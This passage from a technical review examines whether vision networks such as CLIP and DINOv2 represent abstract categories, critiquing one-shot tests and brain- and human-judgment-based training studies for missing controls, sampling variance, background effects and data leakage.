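The number of kinds in a category also affects the score. Home appliance contains only a washer and a microwave, so one of its two kinds always has an example, and recognition alone would give a score of 56%. For vehicle, which has six kinds, recognition alone would give 27%.

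WordNet's groupings also change from one set to another. In the eight-category set, the bulldozer, barrow, covered wagon and snowmobile are vehicles, along with the airliner and canoe. In the nine-category set, the first four are containers, along with the beer mug, mailbox and coffin, while the airliner and canoe are "craft", so a network that still groups the bulldozer with the airliner is marked wrong. In the seven-category set, a football helmet is clothing but a welder's mask is a protective covering, like the umbrella. These labels follow WordNet's definitions, but they are a poor standard for what a person would infer from one photograph.

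The edited hierarchy in BREEDS avoids some of this. Its garment class includes trench coats, ponchos, miniskirts, cardigans and aprons, but no hats or socks. Santurkar and colleagues also sampled the same number of narrow categories for each broad class in a task, so that no class benefited from having fewer kinds. However, generalizing from a poncho to a cardigan requires less abstraction than generalizing from a helmet to a sock.

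### The luck of the draw

The eight groups allow 19,440 combinations of example kinds, not counting the choice of photographs, which can itself greatly change a score.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, retrained a small DINOv2 network on one satellite image per category. Its accuracy ranged from below 50% to above 80%, depending on the images drawn. They note that earlier studies often averaged about three draws, few enough that the top-ranked model could be a matter of chance. Chen and colleagues used 100 draws.

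Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, searched for the best and worst examples instead of drawing them at random. They tested systems that had learned from many small practice trials, and repeatedly swapped one labelled image for whichever of 400 candidates changed the accuracy most. In five-way one-shot trials on miniImageNet, a nearest-prototype system averaged 53%. The best examples raised this to 76%, and the worst lowered it to 5%, far below the 20% expected from guessing. Such bad examples were rare, but most looked ordinary and representative, so an experimenter who picked typical-looking photographs by eye would not necessarily avoid them.

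*Tiny models from tiny data* (2024) explains that testing more photographs per draw measures the accuracy of each draw more precisely but does not reduce the differences between draws. For the variation caused by the examples, the relevant sample size in the Chen test is the 100 draws, not the tens of thousands of test photographs.

The smaller DINOv2 network scored 1.55 points higher on average over 100 paired trials (P = 0.0007), which implies that the difference between the two networks had a standard deviation of about 4.4 points across trials. If the differences follow a bell curve, the larger network still did better in more than a third of the trials.

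This test covers only new draws from the same photographs. In *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) call the resulting confidence interval "closed" and distinguish it from an "open" one, which also allows for new photographs and categories. They estimated the open interval by never using the same image in two trials. For a linear readout on CLIP with 840 photographs of textures, the closed interval was 79.6% ± 0.5 and the open one was 84.0% ± 4.5. The DINOv2 result is supported only in the closed sense.

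The example's background also affects the score. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) found that in models such as CLIP, an image's embedding is close to the sum of a part for the object and a part for the background. Suppose the labelled bird is a swan on a lake and the labelled ungulate is a goat in a meadow. A duck on grass then resembles the swan in the object part and the goat in the background part. Varied backgrounds would partly cancel out if each category had many examples, but in a one-shot test each has only one.

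*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tested the effect of backgrounds with 23,176 composite images, keeping each bird the same size and in the same position. Moving birds away from their usual type of background lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons across several models and procedures, though flaws in the composites and differences between scenes may have contributed. Backgrounds can also lead a network to the right answer for the wrong reason. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP relies heavily on railway tracks to identify trains. A network might similarly match a harp with an electric guitar because both photographs show a stage.

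### The choice of readout

With one example per category, the choice between simple readouts seems to matter little. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, compared several methods in five-way trials on nine image collections. On CLIP's embeddings, nearest-prototype classification scored 68.7% and a linear readout scored 69.1%. All the methods that left the network unchanged scored between 68.0% and 69.9%. This 1.9-point spread is much smaller than the fourteen-point gap that Ahn and colleagues found with a full set of training images.

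Retraining the whole network on the five labelled images raised the score to 75.0%. A low score with a fixed network therefore doesn't show how well the same network could do after retraining. But retraining can change what the network represents, so the fixed version is the better test of what it had already learned.

The linear readout did relatively badly as the number of categories grew, which may have lowered Chen and colleagues' 50-way concrete scores more than their eight-way abstract scores. A different readout might therefore widen the gap between concrete and abstract scores. However, the comparison of readouts used narrow categories, and the readouts might differ more when a category contains several separate clusters.

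The source of the embedding can matter more than the readout. *Improved Few-Shot Image Classification Through Multiple-Choice Questions* (2024) describes a small demonstration with photographs of black and white pets. One-shot accuracy was about 55% with embeddings from a captioning model's image encoder, and just under 90% with embeddings from the part of the same model that produces text, taken after the model was given a question about the image. A score therefore applies only to the embeddings tested, which may omit or obscure information available elsewhere in the model.

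### Familiar objects and familiar photographs

Chen and colleagues call the 50 test categories "unseen", but they were absent only from the later training on brain recordings. DINOv2 was originally trained on 142 million selected images, which, according to Meta's description of the model, include the full ImageNet collection. The test photographs also come from ImageNet, so DINOv2 had very probably already processed many of them, though without their labels.

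Luo, Wu and colleagues left ImageNet out of their comparison to avoid this kind of leakage. Chen and colleagues do not discuss it. Their scores on concrete categories may be high partly because the networks had already been trained on similar objects or the same photographs, so the scores are weak evidence that a network can learn a truly new kind of object from one image.

Unfamiliarity with the objects is a less likely explanation for the low abstract scores. A network such as DINOv2 that has processed many images of socks and helmets should have good features for both, even if it fails to group them together. Exposure could directly help CLIP with the broad categories, because some of its training texts presumably used words such as "clothing" and "vehicle".

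### Controls for a sound test

A better test would use the same labelled images for both levels of abstraction. If a helmet were the example of clothing, new photographs of helmets would give the concrete score, and photographs of socks and hats would give the abstract score. Both scores would come from eight-way choices with the same readout, so chance would be 12.5% for each. Chen and colleagues already ran trials with both types of photograph, so they could calculate the two scores without a new experiment.

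To measure the abstract score, the examples and test photographs would have to come from different concrete categories. A model that could only recognize concrete categories, even perfectly, would then score no better than guessing. Each abstract category would also need the same number of concrete categories, and each concrete category the same number of photographs.

Chen and colleagues come close to this separation in another task, where a readout decides whether an object belongs to a broad category such as "animal". The readout learns from five photographs of one kind of object inside the category and five of one kind outside it, and the test uses only the other 48 kinds. But ten of the 31 target categories contain only two kinds, so only one of the 48 test kinds belongs to the category. For these categories, a readout that always answered "no" would be right about 98% of the time if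 each kind had the same number of test photographs, so members and non-members need equal weight in the score.

The one-shot test also needs a human baseline, which Chen and colleagues do not report. People would see the same eight labelled photographs and sort the same test photographs, but without the names of the categories, because a person who reads the word "clothing" has information that the network lacks. If people also put the videocassette recorder with the microwave, the problem is the label. A network's score of 54% is clearly poor if people sort nearly everything as WordNet does. Experimenters could also report the networks' scores on only the photographs that people sort consistently.

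Finally, the wrong answers should look at least as much like the test image as the right one does. Matching a llama with a goat is easy when the alternatives are a harp and a canoe. Classifying a bat in flight as a mammal is harder when the labelled mammal is a goat and the labelled bird is an owl in flight, because the bat's outline is more like the owl's. Experimenters would have to choose these wrong answers using human ratings or simple measures of shape and colour. If they used the tested network's own embeddings, they would select the images that network is most likely to get wrong.

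Backgrounds also need matching, but cutting out every object could put models trained on whole photographs at a disadvantage. *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning* (2021) found that such models did much worse on cut-out objects than models trained on cut-outs. It would be safer to keep natural scenes and balance them across categories, so that an owl and a bat are equally likely to appear against the night sky.

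## Whether training on human judgments or brain signals adds abstract categories

Chen and colleagues retrained models on brain recordings, and Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained models on human judgments of similarity. Both groups report higher scores on tests of broad categories. But each training procedure changed several things at once, so the higher scores alone do not show that the human data caused the improvement.

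### Matching photographs to brain recordings

Chen and colleagues used recordings from three people who each viewed 1,200 photographs, eight from each of 150 categories. Each person saw every photograph five times, which gave 6,000 recordings per person. The researchers also collected 206,848 ImageNet photographs of the same categories, almost none of which anyone had viewed in the scanner. They trained a separate version of each model on each person's recordings.

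The original vision network, such as CLIP, stays unchanged. A small network with one hidden layer converts its embedding of a photograph into a new embedding. A larger network with twelve layers converts brain recordings into embeddings, and a third network helps to match the two sets of embeddings. The one-shot tests use only photographs passed through the vision network and the small network, so they need no brain recordings.

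Training alternates between two steps. The first step matches photographs with recordings by optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one pile of sand into another. Let Cᵢⱼ be the cosine distance between photograph i and recording j, and let Γᵢⱼ be the weight given to matching them. Optimal transport chooses the weights that minimise

Σᵢⱼ Γᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

while giving every photograph and every recording a fixed share of the total weight. Without that condition, all the photographs could match the same recording. Training then adjusts the networks to put more weight on correct matches. A match counts as correct if the photograph and the recording belong to the same category, even if the person in the scanner saw a different photograph.

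The second step compares how the two sets are arranged. It uses the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares distances among the photographs with distances among the recordings:

GW = min over Γ of Σᵢⱼₖₗ ½(Aᵢₖ − Bⱼₗ)² Γᵢⱼ Γₖₗ

Here Aᵢₖ is the distance between photographs i and k, and Bⱼₗ is the distance between recordings j and l. The result is small if photographs that are close together match recordings that are also close together. Chen and colleagues apply this step to neighbourhoods of up to 20 items.

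This example with three objects uses invented distances.

| Pair | Recordings | Photographs before training | Photographs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmet and sock | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Helmet and canoe | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Sock and canoe | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Matching each object with itself gives each match a weight of 1/3, and the formula reduces to one ninth of the sum of the squared differences. Before training, the result is (0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2²)/9 = 0.027, and afterwards it is (0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²)/9 = 0.003. The helmet and the sock have moved closer together because their recordings were similar, without anyone having to label them both as clothing.

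For the CLIP network, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance fell steadily during training for both the 150 training categories and the 50 test categories. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because training also changes the network that processes the recordings, so the two sets of embeddings can become more alike without the photographs taking on an arrangement that was already in the brain data. Chen and colleagues also show that CLIP's dissimilarity matrix for the test categories came to resemble the brain's, but readers have to judge the resemblance by eye.

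### Gains on the 50 test categories

After training, most of the networks did better at one-shot classification of broad categories. The table shows the gain in percentage points, averaged over the sets of two to nine broad categories.

| | Base-size network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| SimCLR | 12.4 | 11.5 |
| DINOv2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The base-size CLIP network gained 20.5 points at telling living from non-living things. It must have become much better at classifying kinds for which it was given no example, because even perfect recognition of individual kinds would score only two points above guessing on that test.

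DINOv2 gained much less. The smallest network showed no significant average gain with any of the three people's recordings, and only one of its 24 comparisons (eight sets of categories for each of three people) was significant. On the set of eight broad categories, the two larger networks did not change significantly with the second person's recordings (P = 0.17 and P = 0.33).

The base-size networks improved at deciding whether 48 kinds of object without an example belong to a broad category. CLIP gained 11.5 points, SimCLR 13.6 and DINOv2 9.1. Most of those kinds do not belong, so some of the gain could come from answering "no" more often.

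Other measures of CLIP's organisation improved too. Its silhouette coefficient rose from 0.144 to 0.239 for the eight broad categories and from 0.044 to 0.127 for the three broadest. It agreed with people on 49.94% of the THINGS triplets, up from 43.74%. But the correlation between its arrangement of the 50 categories and WordNet's rose only from 0.64 to about 0.70, so CLIP already had much of that arrangement before the training, even though its one-shot scores were low.

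### The missing control

Training added information from category labels as well as from brain recordings, because Chen and colleagues used the labels of all 206,848 training photographs to decide which matches were correct. If they had replaced the recordings with an arbitrary code for each category, training would still have taught the small network to represent photographs of the same category similarly. The network would have had to give less weight to differences in pose, lighting and background, and it would probably have done the same for new kinds of object.

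Reducing the differences between photographs of the same kind of object can improve scores on broad categories without bringing related kinds closer together. In the formula of Sorscher and colleagues, a category with a smaller radius is easier to learn from one example if the distance between centres stays the same. The silhouette can also rise. For example, two kinds of clothing and two kinds of vehicle might all be 10 units apart. If photographs of the same kind move from 5 units apart to 1, the silhouette for the broad categories rises from 0.25 to 0.45, even though the two kinds of clothing are still as far from each other as they are from the vehicles.

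Chen and colleagues argue that the gains came from the closer match with the brain, because models with a smaller Gromov-Wasserstein distance had higher silhouette scores. Across 20 models, the correlation was −0.95 for the eight broad categories, but it was −0.97 for the 50 narrow ones, where the relations between kinds matter much less. Tighter clusters could explain both correlations. One-shot scores also rose as the distance fell during training, but any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated.

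The three people's recordings also gave very similar results. For each network in the table, the standard deviation of the average gain across people was at most 0.54 points. This could be because people's brains organise objects in much the same way, or because the gain came mainly from the labels, which were the same for all three.

A control without brain recordings, or with mismatched ones, would help separate these explanations, but Chen and colleagues report neither. Some later studies of brain training include such a control. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes one in which a language model learns from fMRI images in scrambled order, so that they no longer match the text. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) used recordings shifted in time to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a fixed network. With correctly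 timed recordings, the adapter raised the score for predicting brain responses from 0.291 to 0.326. With shifted recordings, the score fell about 0.07 below that of a matched control, so the gain depended on the recordings matching the stimuli.

The most useful control for Chen and colleagues' experiment would swap brain recordings between whole categories, for example by pairing every photograph of a camera with the recordings for photographs of horses. Photographs in the same category would still cluster together, but the relations between categories would be wrong. If CLIP still gained 20 points on distinguishing living from non-living things, the brain's organisation could not explain the gain.

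A closer match with the brain does not always improve classification. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) found that training vision models on brain data improved their predictions of brain responses but consistently lowered their accuracy on ImageNet. Because ImageNet's labels are narrow, this does not contradict the results for broad categories, but it makes it harder to attribute the improvement to brain data in a procedure that also used labels.

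### A teacher fitted to human choices

Muttenthaler and colleagues started from the THINGS odd-one-out choices, which cover only 1,854 photographs. Training DINOv1 and SigLIP directly on these choices nearly always lowered their one-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used the choices to adjust one large model, the teacher, and had it judge a far larger set of photographs. They used the resulting dataset, AligNet, to train other networks, the students.

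The teacher is a large version of SigLIP that represents each image by 1,152 numbers. Its network stays unchanged. The researchers fitted only a matrix W and a list of constants b, which turn each embedding x into a new one:

x′ = Wx + b

The similarity of two images is the dot product of their new embeddings. For a triplet of images i, j and k, the teacher's probability that i and j are the most similar pair is

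p(i, j) = exp(x′ᵢ·x′ⱼ) / [exp(x′ᵢ·x′ⱼ) + exp(x′ᵢ·x′ₖ) + exp(x′ⱼ·x′ₖ)]

The researchers chose W and b so that these probabilities matched people's choices, including how much people were likely to disagree. A penalty kept W close to a simple rescaling, so that images the teacher already placed close together would mostly stay close. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.24% to 61.70%, not far below the noise ceiling of 66.67%.

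The researchers then grouped about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs into clusters according to the teacher's new embeddings. They drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, without using ImageNet's labels. For each triplet, the teacher gave a probability to each of the three possible pairs. The researchers trained all the parameters of each student to reproduce these probabilities by minimising

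(1/B) Σₛ Σₘ pₛₘ log(pₛₘ / qₛₘ) + λ‖θ − θ*‖²

where B is the number of triplets in a batch, and pₛₘ and qₛₘ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for pair m in triplet s. The first part, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree exactly. In the second part, θ stands for the student's parameters and θ* for their starting values, so large changes to the network carry a penalty. This helps to preserve what the student learned in its original training.

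Suppose a triplet shows a lizard, a camel and a fig. The teacher gives a probability of 0.80 to lizard and camel, 0.15 to lizard and fig, and 0.05 to camel and fig. A student that gives 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 has a divergence of 0.84. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the divergence falls to 0.03. Over millions of such triplets, the student learns to place lizards closer to camels than to figs.

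### Scores after AligNet training

Every student improved on the coarse triplets of the Levels dataset, which show three different kinds of thing. In the *Nature* text, Muttenthaler and colleagues give a range of 65.70% to 68.56% after training, though the largest classifier scored 68.60%. All the students scored above the 61.92% agreement between people. They can do this without understanding the images better than people do, because they learned from a teacher fitted to many people's choices and so can predict the majority's answer more often than one person with individual preferences.

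The students also did better at one-shot classification. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four models on ten datasets and found a gain in 32 of the 40 cases. DINOv2's accuracy on a dataset of cat and dog breeds rose 2.7-fold. But most of these datasets use narrow labels, such as species of bird, types of flower or models of car, so the gains are weak evidence of whether a student shown a helmet can recognize that a sock belongs to the same abstract category.

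BREEDS is a closer test of abstraction, because the readout learns each broad class from some kinds of object and then has to classify other kinds. Muttenthaler and colleagues kept each network fixed and trained only a linear readout on the first half of the kinds. AligNet training improved every type of model on all four BREEDS tasks, and it more than doubled the medium-sized classifier's accuracy on the task with 13 broad classes. Before AligNet training, the smallest of the three classifiers did best on all four tasks and the largest did worst, but the training reversed this order.

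The readouts were trained on many labelled photographs, so these gains did not come from one-shot tests. The unseen kinds were also new only to the readout. AligNet's triplets and the kinds in BREEDS both come from ImageNet, so the students had probably learned the teacher's judgments about both the seen and the unseen kinds. A student may therefore recognise a dalmatian as a dog because the teacher placed dalmatians near poodles. Chen and colleagues' test is stricter in this respect because the training on brain recordings excluded the 50 test categories.

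### The comparison without human judgments

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested their procedure without the human data. They built a second dataset, UnAligNet, with the same teacher but without the adjustment to people's choices. They also applied the linear adjustment to the students' own embeddings, leaving those networks unchanged. The table shows agreement with people on coarse triplets.

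| | Untreated | Linear adjustment only | UnAligNet | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 22 million parameters | 40.08% | 46.29% | 58.82% | 67.09% |
| Classifier, 87 million parameters | 36.10% | 40.96% | 56.15% | 67.72% |
| Classifier, 305 million parameters | 35.45% | 41.84% | 57.75% | 68.60% |
| CapPa | 42.99% | 66.73% | 53.55% | 66.06% |
| DINOv1 | 52.44% | 57.82% | 55.86% | 65.70% |
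| DINOv2 | 57.38% | 66.09% | 49.37% | 68.56% |
| SigLIP | 46.88% | 68.17% | 51.72% | 68.47% |

For the three classifiers, copying a stronger model without using any of the human choices produced roughly two thirds of the improvement. For DINOv2, copying the unadjusted teacher lowered agreement by eight points, while copying the adjusted one raised it by eleven. The human choices clearly mattered on this test, but how much they mattered depended on the student model.

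Human judgments mattered less for one-shot classification. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that AligNet beat UnAligNet in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset. This advantage was statistically significant but much smaller than the gain over untreated networks. They conclude that the gains with few examples come largely from the teacher and the method of copying it. Better one-shot scores on these mostly narrow datasets are therefore weak evidence that the networks were held back by a lack of human-like organisation.

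The researchers also measured how the distances between photographs changed in the medium-sized classifier, in standard deviations of all the changes. With AligNet, photographs from the same superordinate category, such as two different kinds of animal, moved about 0.75 closer, and photographs from different superordinate categories moved about 0.40 further apart. With UnAligNet, photographs from the same category moved about 0.83 closer, and those from different categories moved about 0.10 closer. So even the unadjusted teacher moved photographs from the same superordinate category closer together than photographs from different ones, though the difference was smaller than with AligNet.

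The clearest difference was within narrow categories. UnAligNet moved photographs of the same kind of object further apart, apparently because of colour and style, while AligNet moved them closer together. The researchers asked 49 people to rate how similar the content was in the 200 pairs of photographs on which the two versions disagreed most. Every person gave higher ratings on average to the pairs that AligNet placed closer together. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with AligNet's similarities and at −0.12 with UnAligNet's. Because both photographs in each pair came from the same ImageNet category, this experiment does not test broad categories.

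On BREEDS, even the teacher improved when the researchers trained it on AligNet, and some students scored higher than the original teacher on the task with 30 classes. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that the human data matter more here than the teacher does. This support is indirect, and a direct comparison with UnAligNet would be more convincing, but they report no BREEDS scores for it.

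### New knowledge or a change of emphasis

Both groups describe the training as adding something the networks lacked. Chen and colleagues write about transferring "human conceptual structures", and Muttenthaler and colleagues write about "infusing neural networks with additional human knowledge". Alternatively, the networks may have already encoded the broad categories, and training may have given more weight to the features that distinguish them.

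Giving more weight to information an embedding already contains can greatly improve one-shot accuracy. In the earlier example of an embedding of 400 numbers, where only the first separates animals from objects, a one-shot readout gets about 52% of new images right. Multiplying the first number by five for every image raises this to about 93%. This adds no information, but the irrelevant differences no longer obscure the useful one.

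Muttenthaler and colleagues' linear adjustment can only stretch, shrink and mix the existing features, so it cannot recover anything the embedding leaves out. On coarse triplets, it produced nearly all of AligNet's improvement for SigLIP (21.3 of 21.6 points) and more than three quarters of it for DINOv2. CapPa did slightly better with the linear adjustment than with full AligNet training. For these models, most of the information needed to match people's choices was already in the embeddings.

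The fitted matrix probably didn't supply SigLIP's broad organisation by itself, although a matrix with hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers could learn where to put each of the 1,854 THINGS objects. The medium-sized classifier uses embeddings of the same length as SigLIP's, and the researchers fitted its matrix to the same choices, but it gained only five points on Levels, compared with SigLIP's 21. If the matrix were responsible, the two gains should have been much closer.

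The classifiers are better evidence that AligNet training adds new knowledge. The linear adjustment gave them only about a fifth of the improvement they got from AligNet, so their final embeddings seem to have lacked much of the necessary information or encoded it in a form the adjustment could not use. AligNet training changed the whole network, so it could build new features. Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained a network on AligNet from random starting values. On the two BREEDS tasks with the broadest classes, it did as well as students that had ordinary training first. This network started without any broad categories, so it must have learned them from the teacher's judgments.

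The same network reached only about 27% in one-shot classification on ImageNet, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. It had learned to group kinds of object without becoming good at telling narrow categories apart. The large untreated classifiers show the opposite pattern, which supports the claim that recognition and grouping can develop separately.

Much of the new knowledge probably came from the teacher, which had already learned from millions of images paired with text, rather than from the people who judged the THINGS photographs. UnAligNet passed some of that learning on to the classifiers, and their agreement with people rose by about 20 points.

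Chen and colleagues' results fit the change of emphasis better. Their small network receives only a photograph's original embedding, so any information that separates an owl from a canoe must already be in that embedding. The network could have learned a suitable position for each of the 150 training categories, but not for the 50 test categories, so it must have learned something that applies more widely, such as giving more weight to features that animals share. Some test categories may have been closely related to training categories, which would make this easier. Chen and colleagues do not report how much the gains depended on such relationships.

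This counts against their stronger claim that untreated models cannot capture the relations between concepts. A small network trained on other categories could hardly have improved CLIP's score by 20.5 points if CLIP's embeddings had contained no usable distinction between living and non-living things. Irrelevant variation that obscured the distinction in one-shot classification better explains the low score before training.

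The result may not extend to categories such as clothing and equipment. Living things share visible features, and CLIP's gain on telling living from non-living things was about twice its average gain across all category sets. Neither group reports how much its training helps a model place a sock in the same category as a helmet.

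## Whether larger models and language help at abstract levels

Chen and colleagues predict that more parameters and more data will mainly improve recognition and do little to help a network put a sock in the same category as a helmet. Their DINOv2 comparison tests only the number of parameters, because all three model sizes were trained on the same 142 million images. Scores on broad categories were flat across the three sizes, but this leaves open whether training on more images, or on images with text, would help.

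The effect of size is also hard to judge from DINOv2, because Meta trained the smaller public versions to copy its largest network, which has about 1.1 billion parameters. A small version may therefore have inherited groupings it could not have learned alone. The three ImageNet classifiers that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested learned from labels instead, and size did not help them either. On the THINGS odd-one-out triplets, the smallest matched people's choices 39.28% of the time and the largest 34.84%, barely above guessing. After AligNet training the order reversed, with 59.44% for the smallest and 60.75% for the largest. Large networks can therefore learn broad relations at least as well as small ones, but only if the training rewards learning those relations.

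### Learning a hidden rule from photographs

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) compared 86 trained networks that differed in size, training data and method. In the first task, 91 people delivered gifts to two cartoon dinosaurs with opposite tastes. On each of 120 trials, they saw a new photograph from THINGS, picked a dinosaur and then learned whether the choice was right.

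Each person had to find one hidden rule, which depended on either how metallic, how food-related or how animal-related the object was. The values for these properties came from a set of 49 features that earlier researchers had derived from people's odd-one-out choices, and the boundary was the median value among the photographs the person saw. No photograph appeared twice, so memorising answers could not help. In a second task, 82 people chose between two photographs on each of 60 trials and earned more points for choosing the object with more of the hidden feature.

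The researchers kept each network fixed and fitted a linear model to its embeddings. To predict trial 50, it learned from the photographs and correct answers of the first 49 trials. A further regression turned its output into a probability for each choice a person could make, and the researchers scored these probabilities by

R² = 1 − L(model) / L(random)

where L is the negative log-likelihood, which is large when people often make choices that the model considers improbable. Guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. A model that always gives 80% to the option the person picks has an average L of 0.22 per choice, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so its R² is 0.68. The measure gives credit for predicting people's mistakes as well as their correct answers.

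Nearly all the networks predicted people's choices better than chance. CLIP models were the seven best predictors in the category task and the six best in the reward task. In the category task, fourteen CLIP models predicted choices better than the 49 features that defined the rules did.

| Property of the network | Rank correlation with fit to people |
|---|---|
| Similarity of its embeddings to the 49 features | 0.71 |
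| Number of images in training | 0.52 |
| Number of parameters | 0.48 |
| Separation between kinds of object | 0.29 |

### Parameters, images and captions

The correlation of 0.48 does not necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues, because it pools networks that differ in much more than size. Suppose that two image-only networks with 25 and 300 million parameters both have a fit of 0.2, and two image-text networks with 100 and 400 million both have a fit of 0.3. Size has no effect on fit within either family, yet the rank correlation between size and fit across all four networks is 0.45. A correlation between fit and the number of training images is hard to interpret for the same reason, since Demircan and colleagues' CLIP models were trained on 400 million to 2 billion images, far more than most of the others.

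The tasks also differ in how many labelled examples the readout gets. By the last trial of the category task, the readout had 119 labelled photographs, whereas in the Chen test it has one per category. If broad categories are present in the features but hard to find from one example, better features could raise scores on the category task but not on the Chen test.

Demircan and colleagues note that Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) and Conwell and colleagues (2024) found no consistent link between parameter count and similarity to human judgments or brain activity. They suggest that they found a link in their own tasks because learning a rule demands more than judging similarity. That is possible, but comparing models of several sizes trained in the same way on the same data would be a better test.

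The comparison for text was controlled. It used networks that other researchers had trained on the same collection of about 15 million captioned photographs by three methods: SimCLR, which compares crops of the same photograph and ignores the captions; CLIP, which uses the captions; and a combination of the two. At every network size, the CLIP networks predicted people's choices better than the SimCLR networks, and the combined networks did best. Since the number of photographs was the same, the difference presumably comes from the captions, which supply information that a second crop of the same photograph does not.

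It is less clear how the captions help. The SimCLR networks separated kinds of object better than the CLIP networks did, and their embeddings were closer to the 49 features. Across the full set of models, both properties were associated with a better fit to people, but the SimCLR networks fitted people worse than the CLIP networks did.

Human data improved predictions less reliably than captions did in these tasks. Demircan and colleagues tested networks that other groups had adjusted to be more human-like. Harmonization, which trains a network to rely on the parts of an image that people find important, made the predictions worse. So did DreamSim, which uses judgments of similarity between synthetic images. gLocal, which learns from the THINGS odd-one-out choices, improved the predictions for only two of seven networks.

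### What 162 networks have in common

If networks needed large size or text training to classify broad categories, small or image-only networks might lack features that large or text-trained ones share. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for shared features in 162 networks. They measured how similarly each network represented every pair of 22,248 THINGS photographs, then broke each network's similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. For example, one might give high weights to animals and another to red objects.

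They then paired each dimension with its counterpart in every other network and averaged how well the pairs matched. This universality score is near 0 when the matches are no better than chance and would be 1 if the dimension recurred perfectly in every network. The highest score was 0.54, so even the most widely shared dimensions varied a good deal between networks.

Online raters looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each of 1,059 dimensions. Among the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped objects by meaning, either alone or together with appearance. Among the least universal, 78% had no pattern the raters could recognise. Networks with different designs and training methods thus tend to learn some of the same conceptual groupings.

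A network's average universality was almost unrelated to its number of parameters (r = 0.08) or its accuracy on ImageNet (ρ = −0.04). Six networks trained on the full ImageNet collection did not differ reliably in universality from six trained on the standard 1,000 categories. CLIP training gave slightly lower universality than SimCLR in the family of captioned-photograph networks that Demircan and colleagues had used, but the difference was not significant.

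The CLIP result is weak evidence that text makes no difference. Training method accounted for an estimated 38% of the variation, which is a large effect, but a sample of nine networks was too small to distinguish it from chance after correction for multiple comparisons. Universality also measures how common a dimension is, so a network could have a dimension that separates clothing from vehicles very well but scores low because few other networks share it.

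Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining dimensions reproduced the network's similarities between images. Removing a universal dimension worsened the match about as much as removing a model-specific one. The widely shared, mostly conceptual dimensions therefore contribute no more to the distances between images than the model-specific ones do. This result bears more directly on one-shot scores because a one-shot readout depends heavily on those distances.

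This supports the view that broad categories are present but outweighed, at least for groups such as animals and food. It also suggests why extra parameters may not help, since the usual training doesn't make a larger network give the conceptual dimensions more weight. Training on human similarity judgments, however, raised universality in eight of nine networks.

### Training on names at two levels

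Language can also help in a simpler way than captions do, by giving different-looking things the same name. A child hears the same animal called both "dalmatian" and "dog", but an ImageNet classifier learns only the breed labels. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of adding broader labels such as "dog".

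The researchers trained four versions of Inception v3, an image classifier with 23 million parameters. One learned the usual 1,000 labels, which they treated as subordinate, and another learned 308 basic-level labels for the same categories. The other two started with one set of labels and then trained on both. The researchers compared the similarities between photographs in each network with people's ratings of 7,140 pairs. The subordinate version explained 38% of the variation in the ratings, and the basic-level version explained 57%. The version that started with subordinate labels and then trained on both also reached 57%.

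Training on coarser labels produced structure above the level of the labels themselves. When Peterson and colleagues sorted the embeddings into a tree, the tree for the network trained on basic-level labels had three main branches: dogs, other natural things and artificial things. The network grouped mushrooms with fish, for example, though no label indicated what they have in common. Dogs probably had their own branch because they make up about a tenth of the ImageNet photographs. The tree for the network trained on subordinate labels had no clear organisation.

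The researchers then repeated part of Xu and Tenenbaum's word-learning experiment with the networks. They predicted how far a new word would extend to image q from

g(q) = exp(−n·d) / Σⱼ exp(−n·dⱼ)

where d is the distance from q to the average of the labelled examples, n is the number of examples, and the sum runs over all the test images. They divided the results by the largest one, so the best match always scored 1. Suppose another dalmatian is 1 unit from the average and a poodle 2 units. After one example, the poodle scores e⁻¹, or 37% of the dalmatian's score. After three dalmatians it scores e⁻³, or 5%.

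With basic-level training, the networks matched the human pattern. They extended the word to other dogs after one dalmatian, less after three dalmatians, and widely after three different breeds. With subordinate-level training, they hardly extended it to other breeds after one example. The networks did not learn to narrow the word's meaning after three dalmatians, because the researchers built that effect into the formula through n. The basic-level labels contributed the short distance between dalmatians and poodles.

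Peterson and colleagues did not test whether the networks would generalize from a dog to a cat, because their labels went no higher than the basic level. Their results show that training with common names can lead a network to group kinds of object that already look fairly similar, but they are only indirect evidence about grouping helmets with socks. Labels are also a very limited form of language. A network that learns "dog" as one of 308 codes is not trained on sentences such as "dogs are pets" or "people wear socks".

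### Image-text networks at different levels

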